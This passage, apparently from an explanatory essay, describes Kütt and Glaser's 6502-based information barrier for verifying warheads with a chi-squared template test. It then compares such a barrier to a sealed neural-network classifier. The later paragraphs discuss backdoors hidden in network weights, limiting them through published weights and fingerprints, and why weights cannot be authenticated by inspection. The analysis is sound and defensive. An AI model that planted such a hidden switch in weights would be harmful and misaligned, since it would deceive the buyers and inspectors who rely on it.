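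χ² = Σ (*M*ᵢ − *T*ᵢ)² / *T*ᵢ,

where *M*ᵢ is the count in bin *i* and *T*ᵢ is the template's count. A bin with 440 counts where the template has 400 adds 40²/400 = 4 to the total. The object passes if the total stays below a threshold that the two sides would negotiate.

The program is about 4,000 bytes, and a person can read all of it. Kütt and Glaser tested the device with small laboratory sources in place of a warhead. The genuine object was a cobalt source, and the fake was the same source with a weak caesium source added. They measured each 150 times, and the results fell into two clearly separate groups.

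This shows that such a simple computer can do the job, but the inspectors would still have to confirm that the chip is a real 6502 and not a modern imitation. Kütt and Glaser suggest comparing it with the known circuit under an X-ray microscope, or verifying its age. The template is secret, and they are considering storing it on punched cards. The host would also have to control which objects the inspectors can test. Each one-bit result reveals a little about the template, so inspectors could work it out by testing enough objects of their own choosing.

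### A network behind an information barrier

Leaks are half of the problem, and confinement limits them quite well in learned components too. If a factory seals a classifier in a box with only one green light and one red light, the classifier can reveal at most one bit per photograph, however strange the network inside is. A small classifier could even run on a processor as old as the 6502, which can address 64 kilobytes of memory. The linear classifier with 30,720 weights would fit at one byte per weight, although a practical image network would not.

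A version of the argument from age also applies here. If a network's weights were published before the factory announced its contract, nobody could have planted a function aimed at that factory's brackets. The factory could record a fingerprint of the published file, then add and train the last layer itself on its own photographs. This wouldn't rule out a general-purpose backdoor planted for use against any later buyer, and it wouldn't protect the factory if the supplier did the final training.

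The comparison does not extend to authentication. The inspectors can trust Kütt and Glaser's program because they can read each instruction and see what it contributes to a test that both sides have agreed on. A network of 4,000 one-byte weights would be the same size, but reading the weights wouldn't reveal what they are for, and there is no agreed formula to compare them with. A backdoor in the weights is therefore the kind of hidden switch that the inspectors fear, and it would still work if a 6502 replaced the modern chip.
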